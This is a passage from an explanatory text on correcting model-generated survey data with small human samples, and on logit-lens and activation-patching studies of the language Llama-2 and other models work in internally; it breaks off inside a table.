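These numbers are invented too, but an experiment found a similar effect when workers were openly given AI suggestions. In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025), researchers asked 410 crowd workers to label texts on subjective questions and showed some of them a model's suggestions. The suggestions made workers more confident but no faster, and their labels moved towards the model's. When the researchers tested models against these labels, F1 scores (a measure of accuracy that runs from 0 to 1) rose by as much as 0.56 for some categories. These workers could reject any suggestion, so labels that workers copy from a chatbot without reading the text could inflate scores even more.

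A developer who trains on contaminated votes can still detect the damage by testing the finished model with people who demonstrably did the judging themselves. This test needs far fewer labels than training, so a limited budget for supervision is better spent on it.

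## Correcting model-generated survey data with a small human sample

Supervised human answers can also correct data that a researcher has openly generated with a model. The researcher has the model answer a survey question on behalf of thousands of people, asks about a hundred real people the same question, and adjusts the model's average by the difference between the human and model answers. When West's group tried this, the average error of simulated surveys fell from 35–86% to 3–5%. Most of the improvement came from the human answers, so it depends on those answers really being human.

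### Synthetic tweets in 2023

The lab first studied openly generated data with text. Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2023), in *Generating Faithful Synthetic Data with Large Language Models*, wanted ChatGPT to write examples of sarcasm for training a small classifier. Sarcasm makes up less than 1% of text on social media, so collecting real examples is slow. But when the researchers simply asked for sarcastic texts, ChatGPT kept to a few topics and often began with "Oh" or "Wow". They tried three remedies:

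- In grounding, the prompt contains a real tweet, and ChatGPT writes similar texts or rewrites the tweet in a sarcastic and a non-sarcastic version.
- With a taxonomy, ChatGPT first lists different ways to be sarcastic and then rewrites the tweet in one of them.
- In filtering, a second model discards the generated texts that look most artificial.

The researchers trained the same small classifier on each dataset and tested it on real tweets. They measured performance with macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for sarcastic and non-sarcastic tweets. A classifier that labelled every tweet "not sarcastic" would score 0.43.

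| Training data | Macro-F1 on real tweets | Share that a detector took for real |
|---|---|---|
| Simple prompt | 0.48 | 4% |
| Grounding | 0.55 | 13–15% |
| Grounding and taxonomy | 0.51 | 20% |
| Grounding and filtering | 0.26 | 56% |
| Real tweets | 0.60 | 95% |

Grounding worked best. Filtering produced the most realistic texts but by far the worst classifier, and the last column overstates their realism because the filter and the detector used the same criteria. ChatGPT scored 0.59 when it classified the tweets directly, so training on the synthetic data produced a cheaper classifier but not a better one. These scores come from one task and a 2023 chatbot, but they show that text can look human and still be a poor guide to what people write. The researchers could see this only by testing on real tweets.

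### Doubts about simulated respondents

Simulated surveys have a similar problem. A researcher gives a model a person's age, education, party and so on, and asks it to answer as that person would. *When Synthetic Users Fail* (2026) traces these "silicon samples" to Argyle and colleagues, who reproduced overall patterns in US political surveys this way. Richer profiles can help. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (Hullman, Broska and colleagues, 2026) describes a study that gave models in-depth interviews with 1,000 people. The models predicted those people's answers to a national survey 85% as accurately as the people reproduced their own answers two weeks later.

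Early studies raised doubts about simulated survey answers. In *Synthetic Replacements for Human Survey Data?* (2024), Bisbee, Clinton and colleagues had ChatGPT answer as different personas and found, as several other studies have, that simulated answers varied less than human ones. Hullman and colleagues cite a comparison with 156 published experiments, in which models reproduced up to 81% of the main effects but also gave significant results for up to 83% of the effects that weren't significant in people.

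A large recent test suggests that newer models still have this problem. For *Can AI Stand In for Human Survey-Takers?* (2026), the US polling organization Pew Research Center used Claude Opus 4.6 to build a "digital twin" of each respondent in three of its surveys. Across nearly 300 questions, the twins' results were off by 12 percentage points on average. Almost half the questions had at least one answer that no twin chose. For example, 11% of Americans said abortion should be illegal in all cases, but none of the twins did. Pew also tried GPT-5.1 on some of the questions, and it made the public look more extreme than it is, while Claude made the public look more moderate. Researchers therefore can't assume that the error will go in a particular direction.

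### The correction

Someone who has measured the error can subtract it. The usual method, called prediction-powered inference, has three steps:

1. The model answers the question for a large group of people whose demographic details the researcher knows.
2. A small random sample from the same population answers the question too, and the model also answers for each of them.
3. The researcher adds the average difference between human and model answers in the small sample to the model's average for the large group.

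$$\text{estimate} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \hat{y}_i + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\left(y_j - \hat{y}_j\right)$$

Here $\hat{y}$ is a model answer, $y$ a human answer, $N$ the size of the large group and $n$ the size of the human sample. In an invented example, the model answers "yes" for 70% of the large group. Among 200 people who also answered for themselves, the model overstates the share of "yes" by 12 percentage points, so the corrected estimate is 70% − 12% = 58%.

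Mozer (2026), in *PPI is the Difference Estimator*, shows that for averages the method is algebraically the same as an estimator that survey statisticians published in 1976. Because the model's errors cancel out on average, an inaccurate model only makes the estimate less precise.

To limit that loss, researchers can multiply every model answer by a weight $\lambda$ between 0 and 1. At 0, they use only the human answers. If the large group is very large, the best weight reduces the variance of the estimate to

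$$\frac{\text{Var}(y)}{n}\left(1 - \rho^2\right)$$

where $\rho$ is the correlation, from person to person, between human and model answers. The $n$ human answers are then worth $n/(1-\rho^2)$ answers without a model. With a correlation of 0.35, 100 answers are worth 114. With 0.7 they are worth 196, and with 0.9 about 526. A model that gives everyone the same answer adds nothing, even if that answer is exactly the human average.

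### Results on diet and opinion surveys

*Valid Survey Simulations with Limited Human Data* (Krsteski, Russo and colleagues, 2025) compares ways of producing the model answers and ways of correcting them. West and Kristina Gligorić, who ran the 2019 telephone experiment together, are co-authors, and the paper appeared at ACL, a language-processing conference, in 2026. It uses one question from a US health survey, which asked roughly 8,500 people what they had eaten the day before, and two from Pew's American Trends Panel. The Pew questions ask how people's standard of living compares with their parents', and how well Supreme Court justices keep their politics out of major cases.

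Four small models, including Llama 3.1 8B and GPT-4o mini, produced the answers. The researchers either described each person in the prompt or fine-tuned the model on survey data. They then used 100 randomly chosen human answers for the correction and treated the other human answers as unknown. The table shows the error as a percentage of the true average and the gain in precision over using the 100 human answers alone.

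| How the model produced answers | Error, uncorrected | Error, corrected | Gain in precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt with demographic details | 55.6% | 4.3% | 4.0% |
| Prompt with a persona based on the person's earlier answers | 50.8% | 5.4% | 6.9% |
| Fine-tuning on earlier rounds of the same survey | 34.7% | 2.8% | 1.7% |
| Fine-tuning on a collection of opinion polls | 86.2% | 3.5% | 1.3% |

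Without correction, all four methods did worse on average than a baseline that used no language model. This baseline, which used people's food intake from the previous day and random answers to the Pew questions, had an error of 24.1%. The paper's abstract gives the bias of uncorrected simulation as 24–86%, but the lower figure comes from this baseline.

A random sample of 100 people is already unbiased without any model, so the last column measures the models' contribution better than the low corrected errors do. That contribution was small. With personas, 100 human answers gave estimates about as precise as 107 human answers alone would have, or 114 on the diet question. The best weights averaged only 0.05 to 0.3, so the estimates relied mainly on the human sample. A weight of 1, which gives the simple formula above, made the estimates less precise than the human answers alone, equivalent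 to asking only 57 to 68 people.

Two details also limit how far the study's figures apply. The researchers describe 100 answers as about 1% of a full survey, which fits the diet survey, but each Pew question had fewer than 700 usable respondents. They coded "not sure" about one's standard of living as 6, one step beyond "much worse", which makes the average for that question hard to interpret.

Other studies found similarly modest gains. Hullman and colleagues cite an experiment on moral dilemmas in which adding 100,000 model answers made 10,000 human answers worth at most 11,275. In *Rectification Difficulty and Optimal Sample Allocation in LLM-Augmented Surveys*, Ye and Yoganarasimhan (2026) found that the best weight for the model's answers was zero for 26 of 68 questions in one dataset and 40 of 133 in another. Correction alone reduced the squared error by 3.6% and 1.5%. Most of the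 improvement came from also assigning more people to the questions on which they predicted the model would help least, which raised the reductions to 11.4% and 10.5%.

### Dividing human answers between training and correction

Researchers can use human answers to fine-tune the model or to correct its average afterwards, but they shouldn't use the same answer for both. A fine-tuned model may match the answers it was trained on unusually well, which would make the measured error too small.

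Krsteski and colleagues tested how to divide 1,000 human answers to the diet question between fine-tuning and correction. They tried using from 10% to 80% for fine-tuning and ran each split 100 times. The error was lowest at 20%. Precision was highest at 80%, but that result was very uncertain and came with a larger error.

They recommend keeping about 60–80% of the human answers for correction, except when a researcher wants a simulator for follow-up questions and should use all the answers for fine-tuning. Researchers who want to question as few people as possible should combine correction with persona prompts, and those without earlier survey data or the means to fine-tune can use demographic prompts. This advice is based on one question about food, so the exact percentages may not apply to opinion surveys.

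### When the human sample contains model answers

In these tests, the human sample met the method's requirements by design, because the researchers drew it at random from people who had already answered. Researchers who recruit crowd workers can't be sure their sample meets those requirements.

Suppose that a third of the 200 human answers in the invented example secretly come from the same model. For those answers the difference between "human" and model is zero, so the measured gap shrinks from 0.12 to 0.08, and the estimate becomes

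$$0.70 - \tfrac{2}{3} \times 0.12 = 0.62$$

instead of 0.58. The researcher would have little reason to notice. An average of 200 yes-or-no answers has a margin of error of about seven points anyway. With 2,000 answers from the same source, the margin would shrink to about two points while the estimate stayed four points too high.

Giving the model less weight doesn't help, since the average of the contaminated sample is also 0.62. Tuning the weight can even make the result more misleading, because the copied answers match the model's perfectly and raise the measured correlation. The procedure would then give the model more weight and report a narrower margin of error around the wrong figure.

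A researcher who knew what share of the answers were copied could correct the error by dividing 0.08 by two thirds, the share that were not. But the estimates for written survey answers range from about 9% of participants on Prolific to 84% on Mechanical Turk. The estimate here would be 0.59 if 9% of the answers were copied and 0.68 if 84% were. Workers may also use a different model from the researcher's, which could move the estimate up or down.

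For this reason, a small, verified human sample becomes more valuable as models improve. If model answers correlated with people's at 0.9, combining them with 200 human answers would give the same precision as about 1,050 human answers alone. The researcher could spend the savings on supervising those 200 people, and would also need their answers to check whether the model is as good as it seems on this particular question. This is still a prediction, because current models save too little to pay for much supervision. Hullman and colleagues also ask whether a sample large enough to measure the model's error might be large enough to answer the question by itself.

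### Who has to be in the sample

Besides being authentic, the sample has to be random and resemble the population that the estimate describes, because the correction measures the model's error only among the people sampled. If they are all crowd workers, and the model predicts crowd workers' answers better than pensioners', the estimate for the whole country will be wrong. Researchers can reweight the sample if they know how it differs from the population, but they often don't know all the differences that matter.

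Panels that recruit at random do better on both counts. Pew Research Center allows each panelist one account, sends fewer than two surveys a month and pays an average of $11 per survey, so automating the answers would earn very little. *No Easy Fix for Bogus Respondents in Online Opt-In Polls* (Atske, 2026) reports that no single method reliably removes bogus respondents from polls that anyone can join.

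The human answers also have to be recent. In Pew Research Center's *Synthetic surveys and ‘timely and topical’ questions* (2026), the digital twins put approval of President Trump at 46% in both January and April 2026, while real approval fell from 37% to 34%. Subtracting the nine-point error measured in January would have given 37% in April, three points too high.

A correction that works for the whole population can still increase the error for some groups. On the diet question, Krsteski and colleagues corrected a fine-tuned model with the same adjustment for everyone. The error fell from 13.9% to 8.7% for men but rose from 4.6% to 7.3% for women. The error also fell for the other five groups they list. Researchers who want to report on a group therefore need enough human answers from that group to check the correction. Individual answers remain unreliable too. Before correction, the best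 method's estimates of a person's daily intake were off by an average of 815 kilocalories, compared with an average intake of 1,766.

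## Reading Llama-2's middle layers for the language it works in

Nobody has a verified answer to what language a model works in, so Wendler and colleagues inferred it from Llama-2's hidden states. They found that the middle layers favour the English word for the right answer, even when the model is translating French into Chinese. They think the model works with concepts that lie closer to English words than to words in other languages, though their evidence for this is weaker than their evidence for the pattern itself. They don't conclude that Llama-2 translates everything into English and back.

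Wendler and colleagues' study won an Outstanding Paper Award at the 2024 conference of the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL). Llama-2 is now an old model. Its training text was 89.7% English and only 0.13% Chinese, but the Chinese portion came to 2.6 billion tokens, enough for the model to translate simple words.

### The logit lens

Applying the final readout to a hidden state from an earlier layer is called the logit lens. The method comes from a 2020 blog post by a writer known as nostalgebraist, and here it has three steps:

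1. Run the model on a prompt and save the hidden state of the last token at every layer.
2. Apply the readout to each of these hidden states, which gives a probability for every token at every layer.
3. At each layer, compare the probability of the correct word in the target language with that of the same word in English.

The language whose words get the most probability in the middle layers is the model's latent language.

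### Prompts with one right answer

The lens gives probabilities for tokens, and many tokens belong to several languages. "An" is common in English, French and German, so a high probability for it would not identify the language. Wendler and colleagues therefore needed prompts with one obvious next word that started differently in English and in the target language.

Their translation prompts contain four solved examples and a fifth word without its translation. One of them ends like this:

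```
Français: "montagne" - 中文: "山"
Français: "fleur" - 中文: "
```

中文 means "Chinese" and 山 means "mountain". The prompt stops after an opening quotation mark, so the next token should be 花 ("flower"). In the smallest Llama-2, the middle layers rank the English word "flower" first, and the last layer ranks 花 first.

In the fill-in task, the model has to guess a missing word. Two solved examples come first, followed by a sentence such as this one, which the researchers translated into the language they were testing:

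```
A "__" is often given as a gift and can be found in gardens. Answer: "
```

A third task only asks the model to repeat a word.

Chinese gives the clearest test because many Chinese words are a single token. The researchers found 139 such words whose English translation is also a single token. They also used 104 German, 56 French and 115 Russian words, after dropping those that begin with the same token as the English word, such as "photographier". For words that take several tokens, they added up the probabilities of all the tokens that could begin the word. They tested all three sizes of Llama-2, with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters.

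### Three phases

The table shows what happens in the 70-billion-parameter model when it translates into Chinese.

| Layers | Entropy | Token energy | Word that the lens favours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–40 | about 14 bits | about 20% | None |
| 41–70 | 1–2 bits | about 20% | The right word in English |
| 71–80 | low | rises from 20% to 30% | The right word in Chinese |

Entropy measures how widely the probabilities are spread:

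$$H = -\sum_t p_t \log_2 p_t$$

In the first half of the layers, entropy is 14 bits, close to the maximum of about 15 bits for a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens. This is equivalent to a choice among some 16,000 equally likely tokens, so the lens yields no meaningful word, and both the Chinese word and its English counterpart have a probability close to zero. Entropy then drops to the equivalent of a choice among two to four tokens, and the English word's probability rises sharply at the same layers. The Chinese word's probability rises slowly, overtakes the English word's, and jumps in the last five layers.

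The order was the same in all three model sizes and in every language and task except repeating Chinese words, where Chinese rose alongside English or faster. Wendler and colleagues also found the pattern in Mistral-7B, a model from another company, and when Llama-2 translated into Estonian, which is rare in its training data. The Estonian fill-in task was uninformative because the model's final answers were never right.

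Token energy measures how much of a hidden state bears on the choice of the next word. The readout matrix holds one vector for each token, and a token gets a high score if its vector points in a similar direction to the hidden state. The cosine of the angle between two vectors expresses this similarity: it is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. The researchers average the squared cosine between the hidden state and every token vector, then divide by the average squared cosine between the token vectors themselves. Written out as sums, their formula is

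$$E(h)^2 = \frac{\frac{1}{v}\sum_{t}\cos^2(h,u_t)}{\frac{1}{v^2}\sum_{s}\sum_{t}\cos^2(u_s,u_t)}$$

where $h$ is the hidden state, $u_t$ is the vector for token $t$, and $v$ is the number of tokens. By this measure, $E^2$ for the token vectors averages 100%, and a hidden state at right angles to all of them scores zero. The measure depends on token vectors crowding into some directions more than others, as they do in Llama-2. If they were spread evenly, every hidden state would score 100%.

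The percentages in the table are values of $E$. Squaring 20% and 30% gives 0.04 and 0.09, so even at the end the hidden state is much less aligned with the token vectors than those vectors are with one another.

The lens can still favour one word strongly, because a token's score also depends on the length of the vectors. Hidden states have a length of about 90 and token vectors of about 1.5. A token whose cosine is larger by just 0.05 therefore scores higher by

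$$90 \times 1.5 \times 0.05 \approx 6.8$$

which makes it more than 800 times as probable.

### Translation or concepts

The three phases could mean that Llama-2 translates the prompt into English, finds the answer there and translates it back. Many people had assumed this before anyone tested it. It is plausible because models often answer better when a prompt tells them to translate a question into English first.

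Wendler and colleagues favour another reading. In the first phase, the layers combine tokens into words and larger units of meaning. In the second, the hidden state holds a concept, such as "flower", along with information about the context and the target language. The readout has to assign probabilities to tokens, and the English word is closest to the concept because most of the training text was English. In the third phase, the model turns the concept into a Chinese word and discards what it no longer needs. On this reading, English is a semantic pivot, but the model never has to produce the English word.

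The paper's main argument is the low token energy between layers 41 and 70. If the hidden state were simply the English word, it should point strongly towards token vectors, and most of it doesn't. This is good evidence that the hidden state contains more than an English word, but it doesn't show that the rest is a concept without a language. A model that had translated the prompt into English would also have to represent the target language and the answer's format, which would lower its token energy too. Token energy is about the same in the first 40 layers, where the lens yields no word, so it can't show where concepts appear.

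Later papers often leave out this distinction. *LinguaMap* (2026), for example, cites the study as confirming that models like Llama-2 implicitly reason in English-based spaces. But the study had models translate, repeat and guess single words, which takes little reasoning. In *The Emergence of Abstract Thought in Large Language Models Beyond Any Language*, Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2025) question the widespread assumption that models think in English, citing newer results in which models do better on some tasks in other languages than in English.

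### Limits of the logit lens

The logit lens can't distinguish between the two readings, because it maps hidden states only to tokens in the output vocabulary. Llama-2 has no token for the idea of a flower in no particular language, so if a hidden state encoded that idea, the lens would still show a word from some language. The lens also misses any part of a hidden state that is at right angles to the token vectors, even if later layers depend on it.

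The model's vocabulary may affect which language leads in the middle layers. All the Chinese words in the test are single tokens, compared with 55% of the French, 43% of the German and 13% of the Russian ones. Wendler and colleagues suspect that this is why English had a smaller lead when the model repeated Chinese words. Their Estonian test casts some doubt on that explanation, because Estonian also overtook English in the middle layers when the model repeated words, even though only one of the 99 Estonian words was a single token.

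The lens also does not show that the model *uses* the English word. "Flower" may score highly at layer 50 because its vector happens to lie near the concept, and layer 51 may not depend on that proximity. Testing this requires an intervention, such as copying a hidden state from one prompt into another, which the same researchers tried in a follow-up study.

Before the readout at each layer, a more elaborate tool called the tuned lens applies a correction trained to reproduce the model's final prediction. Wendler and colleagues didn't use it because the correction would have learned to turn English-like hidden states into the Chinese answer, hiding the language the middle layers work in.

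### Models with other training data

If the English bias comes from the training text, models trained on a different mix of languages should behave differently. Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *What Language Do Non-English-Centric Large Language Models Think in?*, tested this with eight models specialized in Japanese, Chinese, French or Arabic. Some were English-centred models trained further in the other language, and some had learned from a mix from the start. The researchers also extended the method to words of several tokens by multiplying the probabilities of successive tokens.

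For the Japanese fill-in task, the results were:

| Model | Training text | Language favoured in the middle layers |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 | 89.7% English, 0.1% Japanese | English |
| Swallow | Llama-2 with further training, 90% of it on Japanese | English and Japanese |
| LLM-jp-3 | 48.6% Japanese, 45.8% English | Japanese |

The other languages in a prompt also matter. In *Beyond English-Centric LLMs*, an earlier version of the study, Zhong, Cheng and colleagues (2024) gave an older LLM-jp model fill-in prompts in Chinese and French. Its middle layers favoured Japanese words when the answer had to be Chinese and English words when it had to be French. The researchers had chosen words that Chinese and Japanese write with different characters, so identical spelling doesn't explain the preference for Japanese.

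Swallow didn't fit this rule. It gave Japanese more probability when translating from Chinese into French than from French into Chinese. This may be because a source language similar to Japanese also makes Japanese more prominent, mainly in the earlier middle layers, as Zhong and colleagues found in their 2025 results. So the latent language depends on the source and target languages as well as the training data.

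The French results are less reliable because some of the English test words also exist in French. This may be why Lucie-7B, a model trained on roughly equal amounts of French and English, sometimes seemed to favour English.

More balanced training doesn't always remove the English bias. *What Language(s) Does Aya-23 Think In?* (Trinley, Nakai and colleagues, 2025) examines Aya-23-8B, which Cohere trained on a balanced mix of languages. When the model translated from English into Chinese, words from several languages, including Japanese, appeared in layers 20 to 27, but English was still the strongest. In the same task, English was strongest in Llama 3.1-8B until the last layers, while Chinese was strongest in most layers of a version of Llama-2 adapted to Chinese. Because English was also the source language, some of its probability may come from the prompt. *Getting More from Less* (2024)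 reports no English words in the middle layers of Qwen1.5, a family of models not centred on English.

### Whole sentences

In these studies, the model mostly has to produce one word or phrase with a known translation. Schut, Gal and Farquhar (2025), in *Do Multilingual LLMs Think In English?*, had four models write 720 sentences each. For every word a model wrote, they checked whether the lens showed its English equivalent. When Llama-3.1-70B wrote in French about a boat on a lake, the lens showed English words for "eau" (water), "lac" (lake) and "soleil" (sun), but not for "du" or "le". In general, English equivalents were common for nouns and verbs. They were rare for articles and prepositions in Llama and Aya.

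| Model | Languages in its training data | Mandarin words whose English equivalent appeared |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-27B | 1 | 71% |
| Mixtral-8x22B | 5 | 69% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 8 | 55% |
| Aya-23-35B | 23 | 41% |

Mandarin is the best language for this comparison because words like "water" are spelled the same in Dutch and English, so the lens can't show which language they belong to. The share falls as the number of training languages rises, but the models also differ in size and design, and four models are too few to separate these causes. The count also shows only that an English word appeared, not that the model needed it to write the Mandarin one.

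Schut and colleagues therefore also added vectors to the hidden states to steer each model towards a topic. Vectors made from English sentences worked better than those made from sentences in the output language. They argue that this contradicts Wendler and colleagues, because vectors from all languages should work equally well if concepts were universal.

This objection is weaker than it looks, because English vectors should also work best if concepts are biased towards English, as Wendler and colleagues describe. A model trained mostly on English may also yield more precise vectors for English sentences. Schut and colleagues themselves suggest that some of the disagreement comes from the tasks. A translation prompt has one right answer, while a sentence can continue in many ways. A model may also encode a concept that it doesn't use when it writes.

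*Language Defaults Before Content* (2026) reports a similar detour with a different measure, the total probability of English function words such as articles. With English as the source language and Nynorsk, a written form of Norwegian, as the target, this total rose from 1.2% at layer 16 to a peak of 47% at layer 22, then fell to 3% by layer 33. With Russian as the target, Cyrillic script had 5–10% of the probability up to layer 23, then 38% at layer 24 and 97% at layer 33. The paper's interpretation is that the model defaults to English and other widely used Latin-script languages in its middle layers before it switches to the target language.

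This need not contradict the finding that articles and prepositions rarely pass through English, because the two measures differ. One adds up English function words wherever they appear, even where the model is about to write a noun, while the other counts only the translation of the word the model then writes.

### Other readings of the same hidden states

The result also depends on the method. *Lingua Franca or Probing Artifact?* (Bayazit, AlKhamissi and Bosselut, 2026), also from EPFL, compares several ways of inferring a latent language from the same hidden states. It covers up to 27 languages and up to 12 models with 7 to 9 billion parameters.

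Their first experiment confirmed the Llama-2 result. In translations between languages other than English, English words had a relatively high probability in Llama-2-7B. The probability was lower in Aya-23-8B and lowest in Apertus-8B, the most multilingual of the three.

They then gave the models exam questions in languages other than English and compared three methods:

- For the logit lens, they generated short continuations from the middle layers and had a separate program identify the language.
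- For the tuned lens, they did the same after adding the trained correction at each layer.
- For a geometric method, they collected hidden states from texts in each language and fitted one cluster per language at every layer. They then calculated which cluster a new hidden state most likely belonged to.

The logit lens assigned much more probability to English than the other two methods did, which leaned towards the language of the question. The gap between the logit lens and the geometric method was largest in moderately multilingual models such as Llama 3.1. In the most multilingual models, both methods gave English little probability.

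Each method tends to favor certain languages, so this doesn't show that the logit lens is wrong. The tuned lens learns to predict the final output, which is normally in the language of the question. The clusters are built from texts in each input language, so they should be good at recognizing the prompt's language. The logit lens uses a readout that was trained mainly on English text in most of these models. Bayazit and colleagues can't say which method is closest to what the model does, since there is no correct answer to compare them with.

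The methods may also be measuring different things. In OLMo-2, an English-centred model whose developers published versions from throughout its training, the geometric method separated languages clearly from the earliest version on, while the logit lens still showed a bias toward English. A hidden state can therefore lie among those of French texts and still decode to an English word through the logit lens. This fits Wendler and colleagues' view that the middle layers carry information about language as well as meaning, but it makes "the language the model works in" a less definite idea than it sounds.

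Maths problems avoid some of this difficulty because their answers are numbers, which don't belong to any one language. *Large Reasoning Models Are (Not Yet) Multilingual Latent Reasoners* (2026) used the logit lens to track how highly each layer ranked the correct answer to the same problems in different languages. The answer's rank changed across the layers in a similar way in every language, although the models' accuracy differed. This suggests that the models process the problems in much the same way whatever the language, but a model that translated every problem into English would show the same pattern.

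## Moving internal states between prompts to separate concept from language

In *Separating Tongue from Thought*, Dumas, Wendler and colleagues (2024) changed a model's hidden states and recorded its output to test whether later layers use what the logit lens finds in those states. They used Llama-2 and six other models and concluded that the models represent a simple concept such as "book" in a way that doesn't depend on the language. Their evidence that languages share these concepts is good, but it doesn't show that the shared concepts are free of English influence.

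A first version of the study, which covered only Llama-2, appeared at a workshop in 2024, and the full paper appeared at ACL in 2025.

### A book, a lemon and four possible answers

Activation patching uses two runs of the same model. The researcher saves a hidden state from the source run and substitutes it for a hidden state in the target run, which then continues as usual. If the target run's answer changes, the copied state contained something that later layers use.

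In the paper's main example, the source prompt asks for the Italian translation of the German word for "book", and the target prompt asks for the Chinese translation of the French word for "lemon". Each prompt starts with five solved translations. The last lines are:

```
Deutsch: "Buch" - Italiano: "
Français: "citron" - 中文: "
```

The researchers copied the hidden state of the last token, the opening quotation mark, from the German prompt into the French one. They did this one layer at a time in the 32-layer Llama-2 7B, using 200 pairs of prompts.

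| Layer of the copied state | Most likely answer | Concept | Language |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–11 | 柠檬 | Lemon (target) | Chinese (target) |
| 12–16 | limone | Lemon (target) | Italian (source) |
| 17–31 | libro | Book (source) | Italian (source) |

The fourth possible answer, 书 ("book" in Chinese), didn't appear at any layer.

The "limone" result shows that Llama-2 determines the output language a few layers before the concept. At layer 12, the state of the quotation mark already specifies that the answer should be in Italian, but it doesn't yet contain the word to translate. Later layers retrieve that word, "citron", from earlier in the target prompt. From layer 17 on, the copied state also contains the concept.

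Before layer 12, the state seems to contain nothing specific to the translation. When the researchers copied it from a prompt that paired random words in random languages, the model still gave the right answer.

This order doesn't hold everywhere. The "limone" phase was weaker in Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B and Qwen 1.5 7B, which suggests that these models determine language and concept closer together. *How Do Multilingual Language Models Remember Facts?* (2024) also used activation patching, but on factual questions, and Dumas and colleagues report that it found the opposite order, so the order may depend on the task.

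### Two explanations of the same result

Changing the language without changing the concept might seem to prove that the model stores them separately. But Dumas and colleagues point out that two explanations fit the result:

- Concept and language are independent. The model works out that the answer should be in Italian, identifies the concept of a lemon, and then finds the Italian word for it.
- Concept and language are inseparable. The model has no general concept of a lemon, only a French one, a German one and so on. It works out that the answer should be in Italian and then translates directly from the French concept.

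If concepts are independent of language, the model needs one process per output language to turn concepts into words, so ten processes for ten languages. If they are inseparable, it needs a separate translation process for each pair of languages in each direction, so 90 for ten languages.

A second experiment changed the concept without changing the language. The researchers replaced the hidden state of the word to be translated, "citron", with the one for "Buch". They did this at a chosen layer and all later ones, because information about the concept reaches the quotation mark over several layers. The model answered 书 ("book") when the replacement began at any layer from 0 to 15. When it began later, the concept "lemon" had already reached the quotation mark, and the answer stayed 柠檬.

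This result still fits both explanations. A model whose concepts are inseparable from language would find the German concept of a book and translate it into Chinese, which it can already do.

### Averaging a concept over five languages

To separate the explanations, Dumas and colleagues took hidden states for the same concept from five translation prompts. The source words were in German, Dutch, Chinese, Spanish and Russian, and the output languages were Italian, Finnish, Spanish, Russian and Korean. They averaged the five states at each layer and replaced the state for "citron" with the average.

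If concept and language are independent, each state $z_i$ is the sum of a part for the concept and a part for the language. The average is then

$$\frac{1}{5}\sum_{i=1}^{5} z_i = z_{\text{book}} + \frac{1}{5}\sum_{i=1}^{5} z_{\text{language } i}$$

The concept part keeps its full strength because it is the same in all five states. The language parts mix, but this needn't matter, since the quotation mark still determines that the answer should be in Chinese.

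If concept and language are inseparable, averaging has no common part to preserve. The average would mix a German concept with a Dutch one, a Chinese one and so on, which the model's translation processes can't handle, so the probability of 书 should fall.

Instead, the probability that the model assigned to the first token of a correct translation rose, compared with copying from the German prompt alone. "Improved translation" here means a higher probability of starting the right word. The paper shows the increase in graphs and gives no single figure.

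To test whether averaging simply removes noise, the researchers averaged over five prompts that all translated from German into Italian but had different solved examples, and the probability didn't rise. They compare averaging over languages to a majority vote, in which the other languages can correct a word that the model represents badly in one language.

The researchers found this gain in all six models they tested this way: Llama 2 7B and 70B, Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B, Qwen 1.5 7B and Aya 23 8B.

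They also had models write definitions from averaged states, which tests more than the first token. A typical example in the prompt defined "apple" as "Fruit with red or yellow or green skin". The researchers replaced the state for the last word in the prompt with the average for another concept, and the model defined that concept instead. By an automatic measure, these definitions were at least as similar to dictionary definitions as those the model wrote when asked directly. Gemma 2 2B, the seventh model in the study, showed the same trend.

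### A shared code can still be English

The averaging test is good evidence against separate concepts for each language, but weaker evidence on whether the shared concept is English. None of the five prompts contained any English, so the average should have failed if each word kept its own language's code until a later step translated it into English. However, if the model had already turned all five words into something like the English "book" by the layers that the researchers copied, the average would also be "book", because averaging preserves whatever the states have in common, including any bias towards English.

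One of the five input words was also Chinese, so the average included the state for 书, the word the model was supposed to produce. This may explain part of the gain.

A later experiment removes the second problem and reduces the first. In *When Meanings Meet*, Körner, Müller-Eberstein and colleagues (2026) repeated the test at 26 points in the training of EuroLLM-1.7B, a small model trained on English and many other languages, mainly European ones. When they averaged, they left out English and both languages of the target prompt, which left 42 language pairs for French into English. They also counted only complete correct words, because different words, such as "organ" and "organizer", may start with the same token.

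For most language pairs, replacing the state with the average gave accuracy at least as high as ordinary translation, even early in training. So shared concepts don't seem to develop late in training from separate ones.

Körner and colleagues also copied states from a prompt that only repeated English words. If the shared code were simply English, these states should work at least as well as averages from other languages. For English answers, they worked best at first, but for Chinese and Russian answers they were no better than the averages and sometimes worse. This counts against a purely English code, although the comparison isn't quite even, because the English states came from a copying task and didn't benefit from averaging over languages.

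Körner and colleagues then read the individual answers and found that averaging produced some of its gains by resolving ambiguity rather than by improving translation ability. The French "avocat" can mean a lawyer or an avocado. The model sometimes chose "avocado" without the replacement and "attorney" with it, because the words in the other languages meant only the lawyer. It also copied the French "tour" unchanged without the replacement and wrote "tower" with it. These gains still support a shared code, since words in other languages could hardly help the model choose a meaning for "avocat" if their concepts were unrelated to it.

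The results were worse for the least frequent concepts, where the replacement led to more errors than ordinary translation from French and Spanish into English.

Both studies used a narrow range of material. Dumas and colleagues drew their concepts from a list of 200 words for things one can draw, and Körner and colleagues used 398 words, all nouns. Both used translation prompts with one expected answer. The models can all be downloaded by anyone, most have 1.7 to 8 billion parameters, and the largest, Llama 2 70B, is from 2023. The results don't show how a current commercial model represents an argument about justice, or whether the concepts behind that argument are equally independent of language.

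### The same method on sentences

*Language Defaults Before Content* applied activation patching to three more recent models and to whole sentences. It used sentences that a model translated well for one language pair, such as Hindi to English, and badly for another, such as Kashmiri to Chinese. The researchers copied the state of the last token from the successful run into the failing one. For comparison, they also copied states from successful translations of other sentences.

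The comparison separates language from content, because if a state from an unrelated sentence works just as well, its effect can't come from that sentence's meaning.

In Gemma 3 4B, copying a state from a prompt that asked for English switched most answers to English from about layer 16, and which sentence the state came from made no measurable difference. One layer later, a state from the same sentence began to do better than one from a different sentence. The same happened with four-choice reading questions. Copying a state from the same question in a language in which the model had answered correctly gave 22% accuracy at layer 16 and 71% at layer 17. States from other questions never did better than about chance.

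| Model | Number of layers | Switch to English | Content | Choice between closely related languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
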